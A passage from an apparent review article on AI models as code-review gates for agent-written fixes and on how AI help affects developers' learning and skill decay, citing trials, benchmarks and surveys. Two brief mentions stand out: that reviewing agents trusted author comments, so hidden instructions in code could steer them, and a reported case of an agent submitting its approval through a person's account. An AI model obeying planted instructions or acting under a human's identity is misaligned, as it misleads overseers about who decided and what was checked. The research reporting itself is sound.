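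The fourth premise fits what happened at the company where the number of pull requests tripled and the share with any human review fell. The third also has some support, since programmers in one experiment accepted half of the wrong assertions they saw. But people's failures don't show that agents review well. To support that claim, Monperrus relies on studies of models' review comments and on agents' scores of over 80% on SWE-bench. Those scores measure how well agents write fixes, and SWE-ABS showed that the tests behind them let many wrong patches through. The second premise needs a more direct test of whether a model can recognise a wrong fix that has passed the tests.

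### Three models as gatekeepers

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested AI review on 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but by the study's final labels, which rest mainly on the stronger SWE-ABS tests, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from strongest to weakest) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. This produced 810 reviews.

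The reviewing model got the bug report and the repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix. It was told to reject a patch only if the patch failed to meet a requirement or had a significant functional defect.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
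|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but each still accepted at least 45% of them at every setting. Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 low-effort reviews and accepted the patch in all 18.

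Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part, publicly filing their hypotheses and methods before the main reviews began. Two of the three hypotheses held. Opus accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, and medium effort was at most 15 percentage points worse than high. The third hypothesis, that medium would cost at least 30% less than high, failed because the saving was only 20%. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory because Shen and colleagues chose those hypotheses after seeing the data.

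The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. They changed eight from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail that the bug report didn't specify, such as the wording of a message, and one because the test was broken. They changed three from correct to wrong because the official fix handled some input that the patch did not. Relabelling after the verdicts are known can favour the reviewer, and the recheck departed from the preregistered plan. But the changes went in both directions, and the original labels lead to the same conclusions about the hypotheses. Under the original labels, Opus accepted 55% of the wrong patches at both medium and high effort.

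Even after this correction, 32 of the 55 wrong patches may have failed a test that requires more than the bug report does, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The other 23 are too few to support either hypothesis about accuracy. Across all settings, the models still accepted about 49% of those 23, compared with 59% of the full 55. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the 23. Overly strict tests therefore seem to explain only part of the problem. However, Claude Opus 5.5 made the judgments about the 32 patches, and no person checked them.

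Suppose agents submit 1,000 plausible fixes to such a gate and 167 are wrong, which matches the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. Across all nine settings, the models accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones. At those rates, the gate would pass about 762 correct fixes and 98 wrong ones, reducing the wrong share from 16.7% to about 11%. It would also reject about 69 wrong fixes and 71 correct ones, so about half of its rejections would be mistaken. With Opus at high effort, about 9% of the fixes that passed would be wrong, and the review would cost around $120 in model fees.

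Telling the reviewing model to look harder for faults might not help. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often.

Remembering the official fix did not help the reviewing model either. Given only the bug reports, Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines changed in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the reports. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it recalled in full, compared with 31% for bugs whose fix it recalled in part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, though the bugs whose fixes it recalled in full may also have been harder to review.

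Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that uses an AI reviewer as a gate, and Zhang is a member of the project. Shen also paid for the experiments and made the final decision on each proposed label change. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. The main result does little to promote the product, since Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate.

### Finding bugs in pull requests

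Model reviewers look better in a larger study. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether AI can both write and review code with little or no human supervision. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, pairs 1,000 bugs from 98 GitHub projects with the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and developers found the other half afterwards. An agent reviews each pull request without being told that it contains a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. Three other models then judge whether any finding matches the known bug.

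The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, included the bug in its top five findings 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97 and about ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, and none of its pull requests is known to be free of bugs, so a high score can't show that an agent would be good at deciding which code changes to let through.

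The agents did worse under several conditions that matter for generated fixes:

- **Bug fixes.** With size and other factors held equal, the odds of catching a bug were about half as high in a pull request that fixed a bug as in one that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks.
- **Bugs that the diff doesn't reveal.** The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines.
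- **Large or mixed changes.** Agents missed more when a pull request was long or combined several kinds of change, such as code, tests and configuration.
- **Private code.** On 800 further tasks from two large repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% on GitHub.

Fix A meets at least two of these conditions, since it is a bug fix whose harm lies outside the changed lines.

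Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only about 8% running code. Some also believed what the author had written about the code. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment and the description both stated that it worked as the author intended. An attacker could exploit this trust by hiding instructions to the reviewing model in the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved that problem.

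Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. They estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. Half of the bugs were, by construction, ones that people had caught before merging, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The estimate assumes that people who read the agent's findings will still catch every bug they would have caught on their own.

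### Starting from the model's review

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 experienced developers, all but one of them working professionals, to review small Java and Python programs containing planted problems, from confusing structure to faulty logic. The developers did 24 reviews alone, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed a machine had written.

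Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. GPT-4's review already included 42% of these problems on average, so the developers added few of their own. Their final reviews listed more problems overall (11.8 compared with 7.7), but two outside developers rated the extra problems from GPT-4 as less serious than the planted ones. Developers kept 89% of what GPT-4 reported and tended to stay near the lines it had mentioned. They were no more confident and saved no time, averaging 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

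GPT-4 is long out of date, but the complete review simulates a much better model. Developers given this review usually reported every planted problem, though they took no less time than those who worked alone. This suggests that better models should lead to better final reviews. But the complete review contained no false claims, so the experiment can't show whether developers would notice the occasional false claim from a strong model. Tufano and colleagues also warn that their sample may have been too small to detect some effects.

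*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industrial use, also found no consistent time savings. Pull requests took longer to close overall, perhaps because developers were fixing the problems the tool had found.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before reading the model's review. This takes longer, but it keeps the model's review from narrowing the person's search. It also makes the 82.1% estimate more plausible, because the person's findings no longer depend on the model's.

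### Shared errors

To reduce missed defects, Monperrus mainly proposes having several independent agents review a change and requiring them all to agree. If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong fixes, only a quarter will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but half will still get through when they always miss the same ones.

The figures from Shen and colleagues allow a rough check of whether two AI reviewers miss the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses were unrelated, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but they shared 21. Requiring approval from both would still have let through 38% of the wrong patches. Some of this overlap probably comes from the patches themselves, since any reviewer might accept a patch that fails only an overly strict test.

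*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that models in the same family are likely to have the same blind spots because they share an architecture, training data and training rewards. Choosing a model from another company should help, but perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

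In Yang's benchmark, combining reviews from different models had no clear advantage over combining reviews from one model. When an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol combined three reviews by the same model, the share of bugs it caught rose by 2.4 percentage points for bugs found before merging and 4.6 points for those found afterwards. With reviews from three different models, the gains were 1.2 and 3.8 points. Both methods more than tripled the cost. Asking the single agent for a more comprehensive list of findings raised the shares by 5.6 and 5.0 points at slightly lower cost.

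A check that works differently from a language model may be a better second opinion. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges already in use at IBM on 100 generated programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. On their own, the judges found about 45 to 63% of the errors. With hints from a separate analytic checker, the best judge found up to 74%.

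### Unstated requirements and responsibility

Even if a second model's errors were completely independent of the first's, it would lack facts that nobody had given it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that without an outside specification, a reviewing model can only check the code against the code itself, not against what people wanted. A second model could work out how fix A affects new borrowers' rates, but not whether the lender wants that effect. A human reviewer can ask the lender, which isn't possible for a gate that can only output "accept" or "reject".

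Monperrus would have people review such changes, but they are hard to recognise. Fix A, for example, looks like the kind of routine bug fix he would let an agent approve. He proposes training reviewing agents to signal uncertainty so that a person can take over.

The reviews that Shen and colleagues collected suggest that a model's review can sometimes point a person to a defect even when the model accepts the patch. In 163 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model named a specific functional concern. In 111 of the 290, it named the defect that made the patch wrong. If a team sent every review with a specific concern to a person, only 127 of the 495 wrong patches (26%) would pass without anyone looking at them. This could add considerable work, but the amount is unknown because Shen and colleagues did not count how often the models raised concerns about correct patches that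 they accepted.

The remaining objection is about responsibility. Monperrus accepts that legal and organisational rules assume a named person made the decision, and he would keep a human decision-maker for regulated code. Elsewhere, he would treat the reviewing agent like any other automated check. Readers of the record could then see that a model decided, which is at least more honest than having an agent submit its approval through a person's account, as happened at Manji's company. The company could also name the person who chose the check and its acceptable error rate. That person could answer for the policy, but probably couldn't explain why a particular fix was accepted.

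Kamalı and colleagues propose the opposite arrangement, also without testing it. In their design, agents help at every stage, from preparing the pull request to learning from it, while people make the main decisions.

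## Learning to program and debug with AI help

If people are to make the main decisions about generated fixes, some of them must be able to tell a wrong fix from a correct one. Most developers learned to do this by writing code, seeing it fail and working out why. A junior developer who has an agent fix her bugs gets less of that practice.

Skill formation means gaining an ability one did not have. It is easy to confuse with performance while help is available. Suppose a new developer at the lender passes the crash report to an agent and submits fix B. The fix is correct, but it doesn't show whether she could have found the division by zero herself, or would have noticed that `choose_rate` also had to change. To find out, someone would have to take the agent away and give her a different bug, ideally a few weeks later. (Losing an ability through lack of use is a separate problem.)

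AI help can improve students' performance while they have it but leave them less able to work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those given a GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than students who never had the tutor, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied how much assisted performance can mislead. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone worked alone at the start and end. In the 20 minutes between, 82 participants could exchange points for hints, at either a low or a high number of points per hint. Each hint gave the correct position of one object.

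The researchers then predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle phase. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had bought hints, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. An employer who judged these people by their work in the middle phase would have overrated those who bought hints.

This doesn't show that the hints held anyone back, because people chose whether to buy them. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, but the results are less clear. From the first phase to the last, people without access to hints improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute and people offered cheap hints improved by 1.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the final phase, the cheap-hint group was as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people without access. This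 difference in speed is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

For the best-known experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do other work while waiting for something, such as a reply from a server.

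After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant beside the editor that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told participants about the quiz but also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

People with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average and people without it in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01), and it means the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Anthropic's summary of the trial describes this as scoring "17% lower", and later papers repeat the figure as a 17% reduction, but the 17 refers to percentage points.

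The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, although Anthropic's summary doesn't give a separate score for them. Shen and Tamkin suspect this has to do with practice, though the trial did not test that explanation. People without AI ran into more errors, including misunderstandings of Trio that the quiz also covered, and had to resolve them alone.

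The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI do everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began by asking AI a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
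| Had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 24% |

This table is weak evidence about how best to use AI, though people often cite it as advice. The top row describes only two people, so replacing one of them could have changed the result by tens of points. Participants also chose their own way of working, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment lets this trial estimate the average causal effect of AI, but the comparison between usage patterns is only descriptive.

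Engineer's Codex objects that leaving code-writing questions out of the quiz favoured the people who had worked without AI. This omission matters less for judging generated fixes than it would for measuring programming ability as a whole, because a reviewer mainly needs to read code and find faults in it.

Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half of the AI users in the trial spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Excluding them, the AI group was 25% faster, so the trial is poor evidence that AI saves no time. But the retypers scored as badly on the quiz as the people who pasted the code, so the AI group's quiz results would still be poor without them.

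The assistant answered questions in a sidebar and ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A current coding agent would make fewer mistakes and leave its user even less to do. That could widen the gap if people learn mainly by resolving errors, but nobody has repeated this trial with a current agent.

### Building with AI, then repairing without it

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, asked novices to repair a program they had just built, a task closer to software maintenance than a quiz is. "Epistemic debt" is his term for the gap between how complex a system is and how well its developer understands it.

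The 78 participants were undergraduates and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. They were randomly split into three groups of 26. One group wrote code by hand, with access to the official documentation. Another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely inside a code editor. The third used the same model, but a plugin blocked each piece of generated code until the participant had explained how it worked.

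A second model, GPT-4o, graded these explanations from 1 to 5. An explanation needed at least a 3 to pass, which meant showing how the parts of the code affected each other. An explanation such as "I added a button that adds the course" would fail. After a failed attempt, the plugin showed two or three guiding questions and the participant tried again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

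All three groups had 90 minutes to build an app in which students choose courses. Sankaranarayanan then switched the AI off and planted a fault in each person's code. The app normally waited for the database to confirm an enrolment and undid the change on screen if the database rejected the enrolment. He removed both safeguards, so a course could appear on the page and then disappear when the user refreshed it. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

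| Group | Average building time | Automated checks passed | Failed the repair, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 minutes | 65% | 8 (31%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 92% | 20 (77%) |
| AI with required explanations | 65 minutes | 89% | 10 (38%) |

The two AI groups built about equally good apps, but twice as many people in the unrestricted group failed the repair (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.01). The explanations added about 16 minutes to the building time, but that group was still faster than the people who worked by hand.

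The comparison with people who worked by hand is less reliable than it looks, because some of them may have had a different repair to make. Most of them ran out of time before finishing the app. Sankaranarayanan reports checking that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment feature before he planted the fault, but doesn't report the same check for those who worked by hand.

The required explanations also covered nearly the same material as the test. In the plugin, participants had to explain how each block of code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the page. The grading guide's example of a passing answer was that the `await` keyword makes the app wait for the database before it updates the list of courses. Part of the planted fault was a deleted `await`. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who have explained a piece of code can repair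 that piece soon afterwards, but much weaker evidence that they became better at debugging in general.

Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption may have helped, apart from the explaining. A fourth group that had to wait a few minutes before accepting each block would have tested this. He also measures epistemic debt by subtracting the repair rate from the building score, which gives 69 points for the unrestricted group. But the repair rate is a share of people and the building score is an average score on an app, so the difference has no clear meaning.

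Six people in the unrestricted group did complete the repair. While building, they had asked the model an average of 4.2 questions about its code, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. This fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's small groups and has the same weakness, which is that people who asked more questions may already have understood more.

### Code that works and code that people understand

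In both experiments, the code people produced with AI was a poor measure of what they had learned. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming* by asking 54 computer science students about their own code. Each student built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. The study compared two kinds of AI help. Half the students used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

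The agent's users built more complete games in less time, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. All the students then added features to their games using only the chatbot. The agent's users did little better at this, despite starting from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent's users did worse than the other students.

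Some of the agent's users reviewed its edits more carefully than others, and comparing them is the closest any of these experiments comes to studying code review. People who accepted changes one file at a time answered about 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for people who accepted changes automatically. The first group had only seven people and the second had six, and the careful reviewers had also scored higher on an earlier test of web programming. Their average was still below that of the students who had used the chatbot, so in this study, reading an agent's changes did not give people the understanding that writing code did.

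Experienced developers can also produce working code without understanding it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten developers, with an average of six and a half years' professional experience, adding features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for up to two and a quarter hours. The researchers counted how many of 136 tests each person's code passed. Three language models graded the developers' spoken explanations of the first two tasks out of 14 points.

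One developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10. Each of the other eight was either above the median on both measures or below it on both, although some were very close to it. Ten people are too few to show how often test results and understanding diverge, but the study does show that a developer experienced enough to review code can deliver a large, working change without being able to explain it. Linux kernel maintainers may ask contributors why a change is correct, and that developer couldn't answer a colleague who asked the same question.

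### What carries over to working developers

The experiments lasted between about one and two and a half hours, while developers build up skill over years. Shen and Tamkin also gave their quiz immediately after the task, and sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* asks what they would have found a day or a week later. People who worked by hand might have forgotten much of what they knew, which would have narrowed the gap, or they might have remembered the errors they had struggled with, which would have widened it.

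It's also unclear whether beginners lose the most from AI help. sicpers.info points out that among participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial with one to three years of Python experience, AI users were much faster and did not score significantly lower on the quiz. But this group was only part of a sample of 52, too few people for a non-significant difference to show that AI did not harm their learning. Sankaranarayanan's participants were novices, and he thinks required explanations might merely slow down an expert who already understands the code.

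Whether AI help hinders learning may depend less on a programmer's experience than on whether the task is new to her. Someone who has maintained the lender's software for ten years already has most of the skills she needs to handle a division by zero, so she loses little by letting an agent type the fix. Anthropic suggests that AI might speed up work that draws on existing skills while hindering people from learning new ones. But she becomes a learner again when she takes over an unfamiliar system or has to use a new library, as the developers in *Beyond the Prompt* did.

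A developer at work can also look things up, run the program and ask an AI, none of which the quiz allowed. A low quiz score therefore exaggerates the harm when she knows what she is missing. A low score is more worrying for review, because a reviewer first has to notice that something needs checking. Nothing about fix A would prompt her to look anything up, so she would have to wonder on her own what happens to the 0.

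Goedecke makes a different objection. Developers are paid to deliver software, and someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall if she completes more tasks. If she learned 75% as much from each task, she would have to do a third more of them to learn the same amount. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI users scored about 75% as high on the quiz as the other group, on average, but saved only enough time to do about 9% more tasks. At those rates they would learn roughly a fifth less in a working day. This calculation is crude because quiz scores don't add up from task to task, and current agents save more time than the assistant in the trial did. They also take over more of the work, so a developer may learn less than 75% as much from each task. Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase by hand, and suggests that developers may have to set aside perhaps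 a fifth of their time to study the code.

Working developers may be getting less practice at debugging by hand. Respondents to the survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they program with AI, they step through code with a debugger less often, read less documentation, learn fewer new languages and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If these reports are accurate, they fix as many bugs but trace fewer of them by hand. The survey did not measure skill, so it can't show whether this has made anyone worse at debugging.

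These studies suggest that a person who lets AI write code in an area that is new to her will probably understand less of that code straight afterwards, and be worse at finding faults in it, than if she had written it herself. It is reasonable to worry that a career of such tasks produces a weaker reviewer, but no experiment has tested this.

### Keeping practice in the work

Sankaranarayanan's results suggest that teams could require junior developers to explain generated code instead of banning them from using AI. The people who had to explain the code kept most of the speed and failed the repair about half as often as the unrestricted group. For the lender's crash, a similar tool could ask the new developer what `late_share` returns for an empty list and what `choose_rate` does with the result. She would have to trace the 0 into the interest rate to answer the second question about fix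 A. A general request to explain the change might not make her do this, because she could truthfully reply that the function no longer divides by zero.

Required explanations would be harder to enforce at work than in a monitored session. A developer in a hurry could have a chatbot write the explanation, and that explanation might well pass the automated grading. In the experiment, 72% of the explanation group found the requirement annoying at first, so many developers would be tempted to do this. A senior colleague who asks the same questions in conversation is harder to fool, but that takes time from people who already have too much to review.

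In other designs, the learner does the work and the AI gives feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large gain. In programming, the developer would write the fix and the agent would comment on it. The trial did not involve code, so it shows only that AI help can build a skill when the learner does the practising.

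*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom debugging exercise. Students prompt a model to write code, the system deliberately adds bugs, and the students correct them. They practise both stating what a program should do and finding where it goes wrong. A team could run a similar exercise with old fixes that turned out to be mistaken, such as fix A, as long as the learner hasn't seen the answer.

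Some products already have settings meant for learning. Anthropic mentions Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode, but Shen and Tamkin did not test any of them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that an agent could detect when a user has only pasted in the task description, then ask them to review their code and restate the request in technical terms before it continues. They have not built or tested this feature, but in their study, people who pasted in the task description understood their code less well than people who described the change in terms of the code.

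Wu and colleagues propose interfaces that encourage people to try a problem before they get help. In their puzzles, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, while the number of hints they asked for had no clear relation to improvement. People chose how long to work alone, so this is only a correlation, and a weak one. But the idea is easy to try, and it resembles the advice that reviewers should form a view before they see the machine's answer. If the lender's new developer wrote down what she thought had caused the crash before she started the agent, her team would also have a record of what she could do without it.

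## Loss of skill and of knowledge of the codebase

A developer who learned to trace bugs can lose that ability if she stops using it. This is skill decay, and it differs from failing to gain a skill, which the trials on learning measured. Coding agents can also cause two other changes that are easy to confuse with skill decay. A developer may debug as well as ever but no longer know her company's system because agents have rewritten so much of it, or she may get worse at something her job no longer requires.

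Each change needs a different test. To detect skill decay, a researcher would have an experienced developer debug an unfamiliar program without AI and compare her result with one from before she used agents. To detect a loss of codebase knowledge, the researcher would ask her about the system she maintains, for example which part of the lender's program sets a new borrower's rate. If the work now needs different skills, losing an old one does no harm unless developers need it when an agent fails.

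### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who monitor automated industrial processes. Her argument applies to software maintenance in four steps:

1. Agents can handle most routine fixes, so human judgment matters mainly for the hard ones, and judging those takes skill.
2. People keep a skill only by practising it.
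3. When agents diagnose bugs and write the fixes, people get less practice.
4. Therefore, as a team hands more fixes to agents, it depends more on human oversight and gets worse at providing it.

The decline may not show at first. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day. In a passage quoted in *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026), she wrote that the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Many of today's reviewers are in a similar position because they learned to debug before coding agents existed.

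Skill does not guarantee good judgment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of medical diagnosis in which experienced radiologists, as well as novices, made more wrong diagnoses with wrong advice from an AI than with no advice. Better tools may also reduce the skill needed to judge a fix. For example, an agent could ask the credit team about fix A's effect on new borrowers. But the agent can ask only about effects it has found. If it never looked at `choose_rate`, a person still has to suspect that something is missing.

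The three premises are also not enough to support the conclusion, because oversight as a whole gets worse only if people's skills fade faster than agents and checking tools improve. *When the Scaffold Stays On* points out that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but that the harm comes on tasks where AI is weakest or absent.

Some writers extend the argument to hiring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, studied 1,154 online posts by developers and found one who described a "Catch-22" in which using AI well takes experience that people used to gain by doing the work AI now does. These predictions assume that companies will still need the same kind of senior developer in ten years and will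 have no other way to train one.

### Skill decay in pilots and doctors

The best-known tests of whether unused skills fade come from aviation, because airline pilots leave much of their flying to automation. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), Joyner and colleagues build on two aviation studies, by Casner and colleagues and by Ebbatson and colleagues, and warn that AI assistants may weaken people's cognitive skills without their noticing.

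In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Judging a fix is more like tracking a position than handling the controls, so this is some reason for concern. But the study did not compare the same pilots before and after years of automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

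In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced a system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures, and treats the result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect because other things could have changed over the same period.

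*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

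*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial with a stronger design, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

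| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain. The less experienced group's apparent gain of about four points nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. Three of the seven doctors did only a few procedures in the last phase.

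The trial doesn't rule out skill decay. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error would allow a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also averaged only about 180 procedures with the AI, and it did not measurably improve their detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies for trainees who had learned with AI, but the study covered only six doctors.

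We can infer little about developers from the size of these effects. A doctor with AI still guides the camera and looks at every image, while a developer who hands a bug to an agent may do none of the diagnosis, so her skill could fade faster. But she still reads code and discusses designs, which may preserve some of the skills that debugging requires. Researchers could still use the Norwegian design to test the same developers without AI, with it, and then without it again.

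### What developers report about their work

Most evidence on lost practice in software comes from developers' own reports. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of software engineers who used AI assistants, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025, and 95 people completed both. Participants rated how AI changed the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more).

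Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and reorganising code as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Among the 88 people in this analysis, no single task's rating changed significantly between the two questionnaires, but the average verification rating exceeded the average creation rating by 0.26 points in October and 0.53 in April (p = 0.006).

This does not mean the engineers were doing much more checking. In April, they rated verification at 2.92, close to "about the same" as without AI, and creation at 2.40. The clearest change was in writing code, which 82% of everyone who answered the second questionnaire said they spent less time on.

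Debugging matters more than writing code for skill decay, and its rating was 2.84 both times. But an hour of debugging with AI may exercise different skills from an hour without it. One participant described giving an error message straight to ChatGPT and getting an introduction to its possible causes. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* also reported using a debugger less and breaking problems into smaller parts less often.

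The same survey found that engineers were getting better at designing systems and directing agents. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. If this becomes most of the job, losing some practice at typing out code may not matter, but losing practice at finding the causes of bugs is more serious, because a supervisor needs to find them when the agent can't.

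Everyone in Vella and Blincoe's study was still using AI, so the study didn't include people who had tried it and given up. Nearly half of the second group lived in New Zealand, and the study ended before coding agents could do as much as they do now. The questionnaires also included questions about skill development, but the answers aren't in the paper.

### Why perceptions do not measure ability

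In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked about skill more directly. They surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026. From a list of challenges they might have experienced, 88 respondents (64.2%) ticked "skill degradation / problem-solving reduction". The same number said AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies, so at least 39 people gave both answers.

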